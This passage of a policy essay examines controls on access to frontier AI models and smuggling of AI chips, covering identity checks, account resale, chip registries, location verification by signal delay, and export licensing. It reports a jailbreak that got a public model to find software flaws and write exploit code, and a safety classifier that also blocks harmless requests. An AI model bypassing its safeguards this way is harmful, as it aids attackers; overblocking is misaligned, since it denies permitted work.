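Nationality is also a poor guide to location. A check based on it would reject a Chinese citizen living in London, who can presumably be a legitimate customer, and accept a British citizen in Shanghai, who presumably cannot. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries. It has not disclosed what share of its users it checks, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

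| Gate | What the provider learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Where the last machine in the connection is | Where the person asking the question is |
| Payment | Which bank issued the card | Who uses the service that the card pays for |
| Company ownership | Who the owners are, as far as records go | Whether the company resells its access |
| Photo identity | That someone with a matching document was present once | Who uses the account afterwards |

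### When a verified customer passes access on

Someone who honestly passes every check can still let another person use the account, or ask questions for them and pass on the answers. Wartime petrol attendants were supposed to match a driver's coupons to the car at every sale. Anthropic, by contrast, may check a customer's face once and then accept requests from the account for months.

Checking identity more often would help only a little. Requiring a selfie before every session would annoy customers, and API requests often come from software running with nobody present to take one. The provider can instead look for signs of sharing, such as heavy use at all hours or a mixture of unrelated work. But a programmer who leaves several AI agents running overnight can look much like a small office sharing one login, and a customer who lends an account to one friend hardly looks unusual.

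Suppose that a provider has a million verified accounts and that 2 per cent of them are shared with people it has barred. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the shared accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 18,000 shared accounts and 9,800 honest ones, so about a third of the flagged accounts are honest. If only 0.2 per cent of accounts are shared, the same detector flags 1,800 shared accounts and 9,980 honest ones, and a provider that closes every flagged account would punish mostly honest customers.

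### Fingerprints at Indian ration shops

Poor households in the Indian state of Jharkhand buy subsidised grain from private dealers, typically 5 kilograms a person each month at a rupee a kilogram. The market price is many times higher, so a dealer can profit by selling the grain elsewhere. In 2016 the state began to require a customer's fingerprint at each purchase, which a machine in the shop compared with Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity database.

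Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), tested the requirement among about 15 million beneficiaries. They randomly chose 87 of 132 sub-districts to introduce it first and used the other 45 for comparison. They measured leakage as the difference between the grain the government sent and the grain households reported receiving.

The fingerprint requirement alone did not reduce leakage. It could stop dealers from inventing customers, but they mostly diverted grain by giving real customers less than their due. A family of five might give a fingerprint for 25 kilograms of rice and go home with 23, because the machine checked the family's identity but not the weight they received.

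The requirement did exclude some of the people the ration was for. Just under a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand, and the value of what they received fell by about 10 per cent. Averaged over all households, the loss is only about 2 per cent, which could easily be missed. The requirement also made collecting the ration slightly more costly for customers in general.

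Leakage fell sharply in 2017, after the state began using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each shop next. This was an electronic version of American wartime flowback. But roughly a fifth to a third of the cut in grain deliveries came out of what households received. For example, if a dealer had secretly sold 100 kilograms a month for six months, his records would show 600 kilograms still in the shop. The state would deduct that amount from his next delivery of 1,000 kilograms, leaving 400 for customers who were due 1,000.

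The evidence for this second reform is weaker because the state did not randomise it, so the researchers relied largely on changes over time. Even so, the trial suggests that a better photo check would not solve resale, because someone in a trusted position diverted the goods after the check. Records of how much each account uses may reveal more, though an AI provider has no fixed ration per person to compare them with.

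### Outsiders inside an invitation-only model

Anthropic placed its strictest access limits on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic gave it to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

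A handful of outsiders reportedly gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Quiroz-Gutierrez bases this on a Bloomberg report published about two weeks later, which said they were members of a private online chat group and that one worked for an Anthropic contractor. Bloomberg reported that the group had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

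Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through a contractor's environment. In that statement, it did not confirm the group's story or disclose when it had first noticed anything. It remained unconfirmed how many people got in and whether they really did nothing harmful. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, inferred that China must already have had access if a chat group did, but this was a guess, and the incident is not evidence that China had access.

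Lindner also observed that the 40 organisations probably gave the model to thousands of their own staff, so Anthropic had approved far more people than its customer list suggested. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, through carelessness or on purpose. The chance that nobody does is about 96 per cent with 40 people and 14 per cent with 2,000. A provider that wants a small approved group therefore has to limit the number of people, including its own contractors, as well as the number of organisations.

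### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

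On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to an official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. At 5.21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

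Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign persons. Its photo check would not have solved the problem even if every user had completed it, because a Canadian passport does not show whether its owner is a permanent resident of the United States, and most American driving licences, which Anthropic accepts, do not state citizenship.

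Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, although the rule was meant to exclude only foreigners. Users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The next day, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide after two and a half weeks offline, and Mythos 5 returned to a set of American organisations.

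### The government's reasons and its critics

The administration's first concern was that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was simple and that users could do the same with other models, but did not persuade officials, according to Fortune (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connects the order to fears that China could use the model or copy it by distillation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had played down the problem and refused to fix it. A senior official quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called the controls "a last resort".

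Press reports traced the order to a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary for export controls, would not confirm this to Congress. According to S&P Global, he testified that the department based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every model it had tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model. These were the company's own tests of its own product, but R Street quotes a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings and thought the questions were ones ordinary defenders would ask. Nearly 80 cybersecurity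 executives and experts signed an open letter asking the White House to lift the restrictions.

The government's fear had some basis, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared a model, and a broader jailbreak might have given the public what Anthropic meant only for its partners. Anthropic expects someone to find such a jailbreak eventually. But restricting access by nationality was a strange remedy, since a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal. It would have made more sense as a defence against Chinese intelligence services, though they could have used an American's account.

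Anthropic eventually fixed the problem by changing what the model would do for every user. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that examines requests and blocks dangerous ones, which stops Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic passes the blocked requests to an older model. However, the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

A critic in War on the Rocks argues that even if the government was right about the danger, it was a failure to have no trusted procedure for judging such a claim. This objection seems stronger than the dispute over one jailbreak. With an agreed test, officials and Anthropic could have argued about the result rather than each other's good faith. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily an attacker could use them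 and how hard they are to discover.

### Trusted access at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI has limited some releases since 2019, when it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for almost nine months because of concerns about misuse. In 2025 it began asking organisations for a government ID before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. Each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, so one person can verify about four a year. At that rate, a network of 24,000 separately verified accounts, the number in Anthropic's February accusation, would need about 6,000 willing people. A reseller could use fewer people by sending more traffic through each account, but that would make the accounts easier to spot.

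In February 2026 OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people who defend computer systems more help with security work once they verify their identity. That April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version of its model, for users who accept closer vetting. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also warned that it might limit access through other companies' platforms, where it has less information about who is using the model and why.

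Anthropic and OpenAI took different risks. Anthropic began with large organisations that it invited, which left out skilled researchers working alone and small hospitals with old computer systems. OpenAI let individuals apply, so more defenders could get help, but it had to judge many more strangers. Neither arrangement stops an approved person from passing on the model's output.

The government has also begun to influence who is approved. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that a second, unnamed developer released new models on 26 June to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. Anthropic has promised to give officials early access to its most capable models for testing before general release.

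R Street notes that an executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing for new models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangements that followed a "de facto" licensing system. In October the administration had still not published its framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies were allowed to share them with foreign governments. A foreign security firm could hardly know whether it had any chance of approval.

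### Legal action against resellers

Closing a reseller's account does not punish the reseller. Feldman, Dagher and Xiao argue in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Lawfare, November 2026) that the US government already has the tools to go after resellers. They call the trade illegal, though part of it only breaches a provider's terms.

Prosecutors can bring fraud charges over stolen cards, and the provider can sue for breach of contract, but neither is much use against someone who lives in China, earns yuan and owns nothing abroad. When Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation in February 2026, Fortune noted that it announced no lawsuits against them. The defendants who pleaded guilty in the Hao Global chip case could be prosecuted because they traded from Texas. Front companies that sign contracts with Anthropic or Amazon from the United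 States are also exposed to legal action, unlike the operator of a transfer station in Beijing.

Export control law would be a more powerful tool if it applied. The June order treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export. On that theory, a reseller who supplies China without a licence might commit the same kind of offence as a chip smuggler. The theory depends on the word "release", because handing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country only if the technology is released to them.

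Harvard Law Review doubts that an answer from Fable 5 releases the model, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department could reply that distillation lets a user rebuild some of the model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review counters that an engineer can also laboriously work out the source code of ordinary software from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

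In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's legal authority plausible, although he thinks the facts were unclear. He has suggested that individual answers could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop controlled items. This theory might support a case against a reseller who supplied a weapons laboratory, but it would be of little use against one whose customers are building shopping websites.

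Mayer Brown considers the department's position new. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. Congress also seems to think that the bureau lacks this power, since the Remote Access Security Act, still pending when Mayer Brown wrote, would grant it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the order a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

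Without arresting anyone, the government can impose sanctions that forbid Americans to deal with a named person or company and freeze any property the target has in the United States. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). That October the State Department sanctioned the business network of a former Google engineer who is appealing his conviction for stealing AI trade secrets, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported. Neither the threat nor the sanctions were aimed at resellers.

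Sanctions could hurt the parts of the resale trade that need American cloud contracts or foreign bank accounts. They would do less harm to a shop on Taobao, whose owner could presumably reopen under another name. Sanctions also face a legal obstacle, because the main sanctions statute does not let the president restrict "informational materials", and Legion LegalTech has already argued that this exemption protects a model's answers.

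Tougher laws would also change how providers treat ordinary customers. An American company can face civil penalties for serving a sanctioned customer even if it did not know who the customer was. Its safest response is to refuse customers who look doubtful, such as a Singaporean start-up with a few Chinese investors, or to demand more documents from them. In the example of the million accounts, honest customers held between a third and most of the flagged accounts, and a provider that fears a penalty will flag more accounts.

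Collecting extra documents creates new risks. Anthropic leaves ID images with its contractor, Persona Identities, and does not copy them to its own systems. This limits the number of copies, but it means one company holds images of many people's passports and faces. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Persona also collects a template of the user's facial geometry, which, unlike a password, can't be changed after a leak. Watching for misuse requires further data, and for Fable 5 Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. A law firm or hospital with confidential files may reasonably refuse those terms, even though it is the kind of customer the access rules are meant to admit.

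## What could reduce chip diversion?

An AI chip, unlike a shared Claude account, can only be in one place at a time, so a government that knows where each exported chip should be can check whether it is there. It can also punish brokers more often, make sellers and data centres investigate their customers, or undercut smugglers by letting China buy more chips legally.

### Registries and repeated checks

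A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every advanced chip at its first sale and at each resale. A company that had bought 1,000 chips and still held 900 would have to show who received the other 100. Surrendered coupons served a similar purpose in petrol rationing, but each chip has its own number, so an inspector could identify the missing chips as well as count them.

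Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre is meant to hold 10,000 chips but has diverted 1,000 of them. If an inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips, the chance that all 30 are present is 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 4 per cent. If only 100 chips have been diverted, the chance rises to about 74 per cent. Small samples therefore usually reveal large diversions but miss small ones, which suits a policy concerned with the total number of chips diverted.

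A single announced visit is much less useful, because a company can borrow chips from another site or, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, put serial-number stickers on replicas. Visiting several sites on the same day makes borrowing harder. Inspectors can catch replicas by testing the chips instead of relying on the labels. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how modern AI chips can prove their identity with a cryptographic key unique to each device. A non-working server could not pass this test, even with a genuine serial number on its case.

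Registration costs little per chip, but visits take staff, and data-centre owners would have to tell a foreign government which chips they own and where they keep them. A registry also depends on honest reports of resale, and it would miss chips that smugglers have already moved.

### How a delay limits distance

Location verification would let a regulator check chips between site visits. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to this. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that people can fake GPS signals and that the signals often cannot get through a data centre's walls. The usual proposal is instead to time a message to the chip and back.

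A server in a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures the round-trip time. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, or about 200 in optical fibre, according to *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*. The chip's greatest possible distance from the server is therefore the speed of light multiplied by half the round-trip time.

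If a chip answers a server in Singapore after 10 milliseconds, the signal has had about 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Signals in fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there. A reply from Shenzhen over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

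A slow reply proves much less. Busy networks and indirect cables add delay, so a chip in Kuala Lumpur might take 30 milliseconds to answer, long enough for the reply to have come from Shenzhen. Using servers in several cities helps, since the chip must be within the maximum distance that each server's delay allows. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes comparing the delays with past records to find the chip's most likely position. That can narrow the area, but the result is an estimate rather than a physical limit.

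The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to detect a move to another company's building across town. Measuring distance also cannot show who is renting the chip.

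The check also relies on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might extract the key and use it to make a machine in a permitted country answer for a chip that had left the country. They propose recognising each chip by features of its hardware instead, and in small tests they identified up to 100 per cent of chips correctly. This is promising, but a working system would have to distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips, some of them owned by people trying to fool it.

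A smuggler could more simply disconnect the chip from the internet. The regulator would then know that the chip had stopped responding, but not where it was. If 500 chips in one Malaysian data centre stopped responding in the same week, inspectors would know which building to visit while the shipping records were still recent. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from IAPS, where Erich Grunewald works, gives deciding where to investigate and finding missing chips as a main use of the technology. Disabling a chip remotely would need further technology.

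### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location checks or a similar safeguard for advanced chips sent abroad. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

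The bill's effect would depend on which method the department chooses. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows for inspections of facilities, written assurances from companies, or timed signals. Written assurances would add little, since a company willing to deceive could presumably give a false one. Company-1 in the Supermicro case allegedly had false leases and a friendly auditor.

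Nvidia already has software that can help verify where its chips are. An early version, which The Decoder described from a Reuters report, was optional and inferred a chip's country from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. The tool is now called Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers can use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them.

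Nvidia gave no start date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone imported. Even if all the covered chips were B200s, they would make up only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, based on Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025. The requirement applies to companies that rent out chips, but a front company can claim to be buying them for its own use.

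Nvidia had long resisted tighter controls. Bloomberg described its new policy as a shift, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2025 Nvidia argued that building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into its chips would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

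The technical part of that complaint now looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. The company's announcement three weeks later also suggests that it can. The worry about kill switches is more serious, but a chip can exchange timed messages with a server without giving the server any power to shut it down or read a customer's data.

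China objects to any tracking of chips. On 31 July 2025, its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China's objection matters most for chips that the United States wants to sell there legally, since owners of smuggled chips can't easily complain about tracking. Chinese buyers who believe the US government can monitor or disable the legal chips have another reason to buy from Huawei.

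### What would deter a chip broker?

BIS had $122 million in 2025 to enforce controls on every product and destination, including machine tools for Russia and aircraft parts for Iran. Company-1 spent 20 times that amount on Supermicro servers in two years. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2025 that a single BIS export control officer was responsible for South-East Asia and Australia, a region that includes the main transit countries.

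A bigger budget would help only if it raised a broker's risk enough to make smuggling unprofitable. In an illustrative example, a broker in California buys chips for $10 million and expects to make $5 million on them in China after expenses. If the authorities catch him, he loses the chips and the expected profit, and faces fines and prison, which he would pay $25 million to avoid. His total loss would be $40 million, so he ships if he thinks the chance of being caught is below 5/40, or 12.5 per cent. The table compares him with two other brokers.

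| Illustrative broker | Expected profit | Total loss if caught | Chance of being caught at which he stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| In California, at a high mark-up | $5 million | $40 million | 12.5% |
| In California, at a low mark-up | $1 million | $36 million | 2.8% |
| In Shenzhen, beyond the reach of American courts | $5 million | $15 million | 33% |

Longer prison sentences would change the first two rows of the table but not the third, because the broker in Shenzhen risks only his stock and profit. To deter him, the United States has to seize chips before they reach him, as BIS did in New Jersey in the Hao Global case. That takes inspectors in warehouses and ports, and help from customs officers in countries such as Malaysia, which began requiring permits in July 2025 for the export or transit of American AI chips.

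Epoch AI's middle guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of all diversion. A broker's risk of punishment is probably much lower, especially outside the United States, because a case can come to light years later, through a journalist or chips missing from an inventory, without anyone being arrested. If the risk of punishment were also a quarter, neither Californian in the example would ship anything.

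The maximum penalties are already heavy. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each criminal violation, and smuggling carries up to ten years in prison. But punishment comes slowly. The Supermicro servers were shipped to Asia in 2024 and 2025, and Willy Sun, who has pleaded guilty, will not be sentenced until September 2027. Until then, other brokers can only guess at the punishment for a scheme of that size.

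Companies with assets in the United States are easier to punish than a front company with an empty office, which can close to escape a fine. Fines that grow with the offence therefore work on server makers. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS estimated that the penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit on those sales.

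More enforcement would be inexpensive relative to the trade, though expense is the usual objection to it. Doubling the enforcement budget would cost about as much as 4,900 H100s at the price CSIS used. A better objection is that heavier penalties also frighten honest sellers, who may refuse to supply any company in Singapore that has a director with a Chinese surname. Hiring more inspectors would carry less of this risk than raising fines, because inspectors help distinguish real buyers from fake ones.

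### Paying informants

Large-scale smuggling needs many helpers, any of whom could report it, and a tip led BIS to the chips in New Jersey.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bipartisan Senate bill of April 2025, would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. For a $300 million penalty like Seagate's, the reward would be $30 million to $90 million, far more than a warehouse manager could expect from the smugglers or wartime shoppers could gain by suing for triple damages. A broker's business also depends on trust, which rewards weaken because each new partner is another person who might profit from exposing him.

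A share of the fine is worth nothing to an informant if the government cannot collect it, and many smugglers work through companies with no assets. Paying informants a share of the value of recovered chips instead would avoid this problem. If BIS seized 1,000 H100s worth $25 million, a 10 per cent reward would be $2.5 million, leaving the government with $22.5 million of the chips' value. Rewards would also attract false and malicious tips, which would take up the few available investigators' time.

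### Making sellers and data centres check their customers

Server makers and cloud companies know more about their customers than BIS does, and can refuse them before anything leaves the country. But they lose a sale each time they refuse, so the law has to give them a reason to check their customers. American export rules do this partly by defining "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable, which means a seller who ignores obvious warning signs cannot safely claim ignorance.

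The rules left two large gaps until 2026, one of which concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed on 31 May that a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that such subsidiaries may have bought Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had existed.

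Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. Until November 2026, American export controls did not stop foreign data centres from selling them computing time, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Chinese companies had used more than 2,300 Blackwell chips through rental deals abroad, according to Introl's *Data Centers as Grid Stabilizers*, a page on a commercial website.

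The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The bureau decides on applications case by case. The rule requires chip exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. It exempts the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

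"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, the department's measure of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800 points, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the rates assumed earlier for GPT-4, that many chips would take about 16 months to train a model of its class. The threshold therefore exempts small customers but restricts anyone training a leading model. If the 2,300 Blackwell chips were B200s in one place, they would have far exceeded the threshold, since they would equal about 5,750 H100s.

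BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot escape the rule by dividing its chips among them. An operator also needs a licence to change how the chips are used, for example to rent them to a Chinese company after buying them for another purpose. Data centres that were already over the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

Nvidia wants to see who a neocloud's customers are, and how much capacity each needs, before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. The company has not published this policy. Nvidia can insist on this check while chips are scarce, because a neocloud that refuses can lose its place to one that agrees. Neoclouds could refuse more easily if supply caught up with demand.

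These checks depend on what customers disclose, and in the Supermicro case the seller's own insiders allegedly evaded them. Customer lists are also commercially sensitive. A neocloud might not want Nvidia to know exactly whom it serves, because Nvidia also allocates chips to the neocloud's competitors.

Chip factories have similar duties. A Chinese firm can design an advanced chip and have a foreign factory make it, without buying anything from Nvidia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for factories and packaging companies to address this. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

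### The licence rule for five countries

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. It took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers who report the transaction do not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or a White House adviser.

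The licence requirement closes a route used in most of the big cases. Exporters could once just list one of these countries on a form, but they must now persuade BIS that the buyer is real before shipping. The rule is less than three weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works.

Smugglers may move to countries other than the five on the list. C4ADS traced some shipments through India, which is not on it. BIS anticipates this and says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status under American export controls. A government that earns money from data centres has more to lose from those measures than from driving out a few smugglers, so the threat may reduce diversion more than the list does.

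The exemption for American companies is another weak point, because Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor were all American, at least on paper. How well the reporting works will depend largely on whether BIS has enough staff to read the reports and visit a sample of the addresses in them.

Most of the burden falls on honest buyers. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) predicts that the rule will raise the costs of data centres in Thailand and give American cloud companies an advantage over other operators there. A Thai company has to wait for a licence, while Amazon or Microsoft can import the same chip without one. Washington may like this arrangement because it can supervise American companies more easily, but the arrangement also gives Thai and Malaysian firms a reason to consider Chinese chips. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19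 January 2027.

### Would legal sales replace smuggled chips?

All of these measures are meant to raise the smuggler's costs. Legal sales would instead lower the price his customers will pay for smuggled chips. In the illustrative table, a fall in profit from $5 million to $1 million lowers the highest risk the Californian will accept from 12.5 to 2.8 per cent, with no extra inspectors. A legal chip also comes with a warranty and technical support, and its seller knows who bought it.

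American policy on the H20 and H200 looks like a natural experiment on whether legal supply reduces smuggling. The United States allowed sales of the H20, blocked them in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and later opened the way for the much better H200. If legal supply reduces smuggling, smuggling should have risen when the ban began and fallen after it ended. The Financial Times found a $1 billion trade during the ban, and demand apparently dropped afterwards. Both fit the prediction, but China's policy changed at nearly the same time, which may also explain the drop.

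| Period | American policy | Chinese policy | Legal sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | H20 allowed until 9 April | Imports allowed | $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter |
| April to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence, and none issued | Imports allowed | Almost none |
| August to October 2025 | H20 allowed again | Regulators discourage purchases | About $50 million of H20s in the quarter |
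| From January 2026 | H200 considered case by case | Limits on imports | Some licensed H200s, until Nvidia stopped selling them |

The third row reveals little about what happens when legal chips return, because H20 sales were only about 1 per cent of what they had been before the ban. Smuggling levels that autumn would have fitted either view of legal sales. If smuggling had stayed high, supporters could have blamed Beijing, and if it had fallen, opponents could have argued that Beijing was discouraging buyers of every American chip, including smuggled ones.

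The H20 ban also doesn't clearly show whether stopping legal sales increases smuggling. The H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's computing power, so it is useful for running models but not very useful for training them. Many of the chips that the Financial Times found were B200s, which were illegal to sell to China before, during and after the ban. The B200 was also new in early 2025, so smuggling might have surged that spring even without the ban.

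The H200 is a far closer substitute for smuggled chips, as it matches the H100 in computing power and has more memory. The January 2026 rule limits each maker's shipments to China to half of what it sells in the United States. The results so far have been modest. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. That was about half its H20 revenue in the quarter before the 2025 ban took hold.

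Huang has long supported legal sales, arguing that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing seems to take this argument seriously, since its import limits protect Huawei and other Chinese chip makers from American competition. If Chinese companies bought H200s instead of Huawei's chips, legal sales would also slow the growth of China's own chip industry, a benefit that a count of smuggled chips doesn't measure.

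The argument against legal sales is that they could give China more computing power even if they ended smuggling. The controls exist to limit that power, and a chip performs the same calculations whether it was smuggled or bought legally. Suppose China would otherwise smuggle in 330,000 H100-equivalents a year, about the average in Epoch AI's central estimate for 2024 and 2025. Introl estimates that the January rule permits at most 900,000 H200-equivalents. If China bought them all in a year and smuggling stopped completely, it would still get nearly three times as many foreign chips as before. For sales to reduce that total, each legal chip would have to replace more than one smuggled chip.

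Smaller sales have the same problem. If buyers gave up 60,000 smuggled chips because they could buy 100,000 H200s legally, prosecutors would have fewer cases, but China would have 40,000 more chips. That trade makes sense if the United States mainly wants revenue, influence over Chinese developers or a record of who owns which chips, but it works against a cap on Chinese capability. Tang and Tran's complaint that Washington has never chosen among its aims is especially relevant here, because whether the sale succeeds depends on that choice.

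The November rule allows chips to be rented under licence. Renting leaves the United States more control than selling would, but it still adds to what Chinese companies can train.

Congress is moving to reduce the legal supply of advanced chips to China. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills that Scott agreed to add alongside the Chip Security Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Nvidia, which lobbied against a similar measure in 2025, now says it trusts Congress to decide which chips China may buy and how many. Blackwell chips are already off limits in practice, so the ban may have little effect on smugglers' prices. Blocking licences for the H200 as well would remove the main legal alternative. Smugglers could then charge more, and BIS would have to catch a larger share of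 them to keep the trade from growing.

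## Where does the comparison with rationing hold, and where does it fail?

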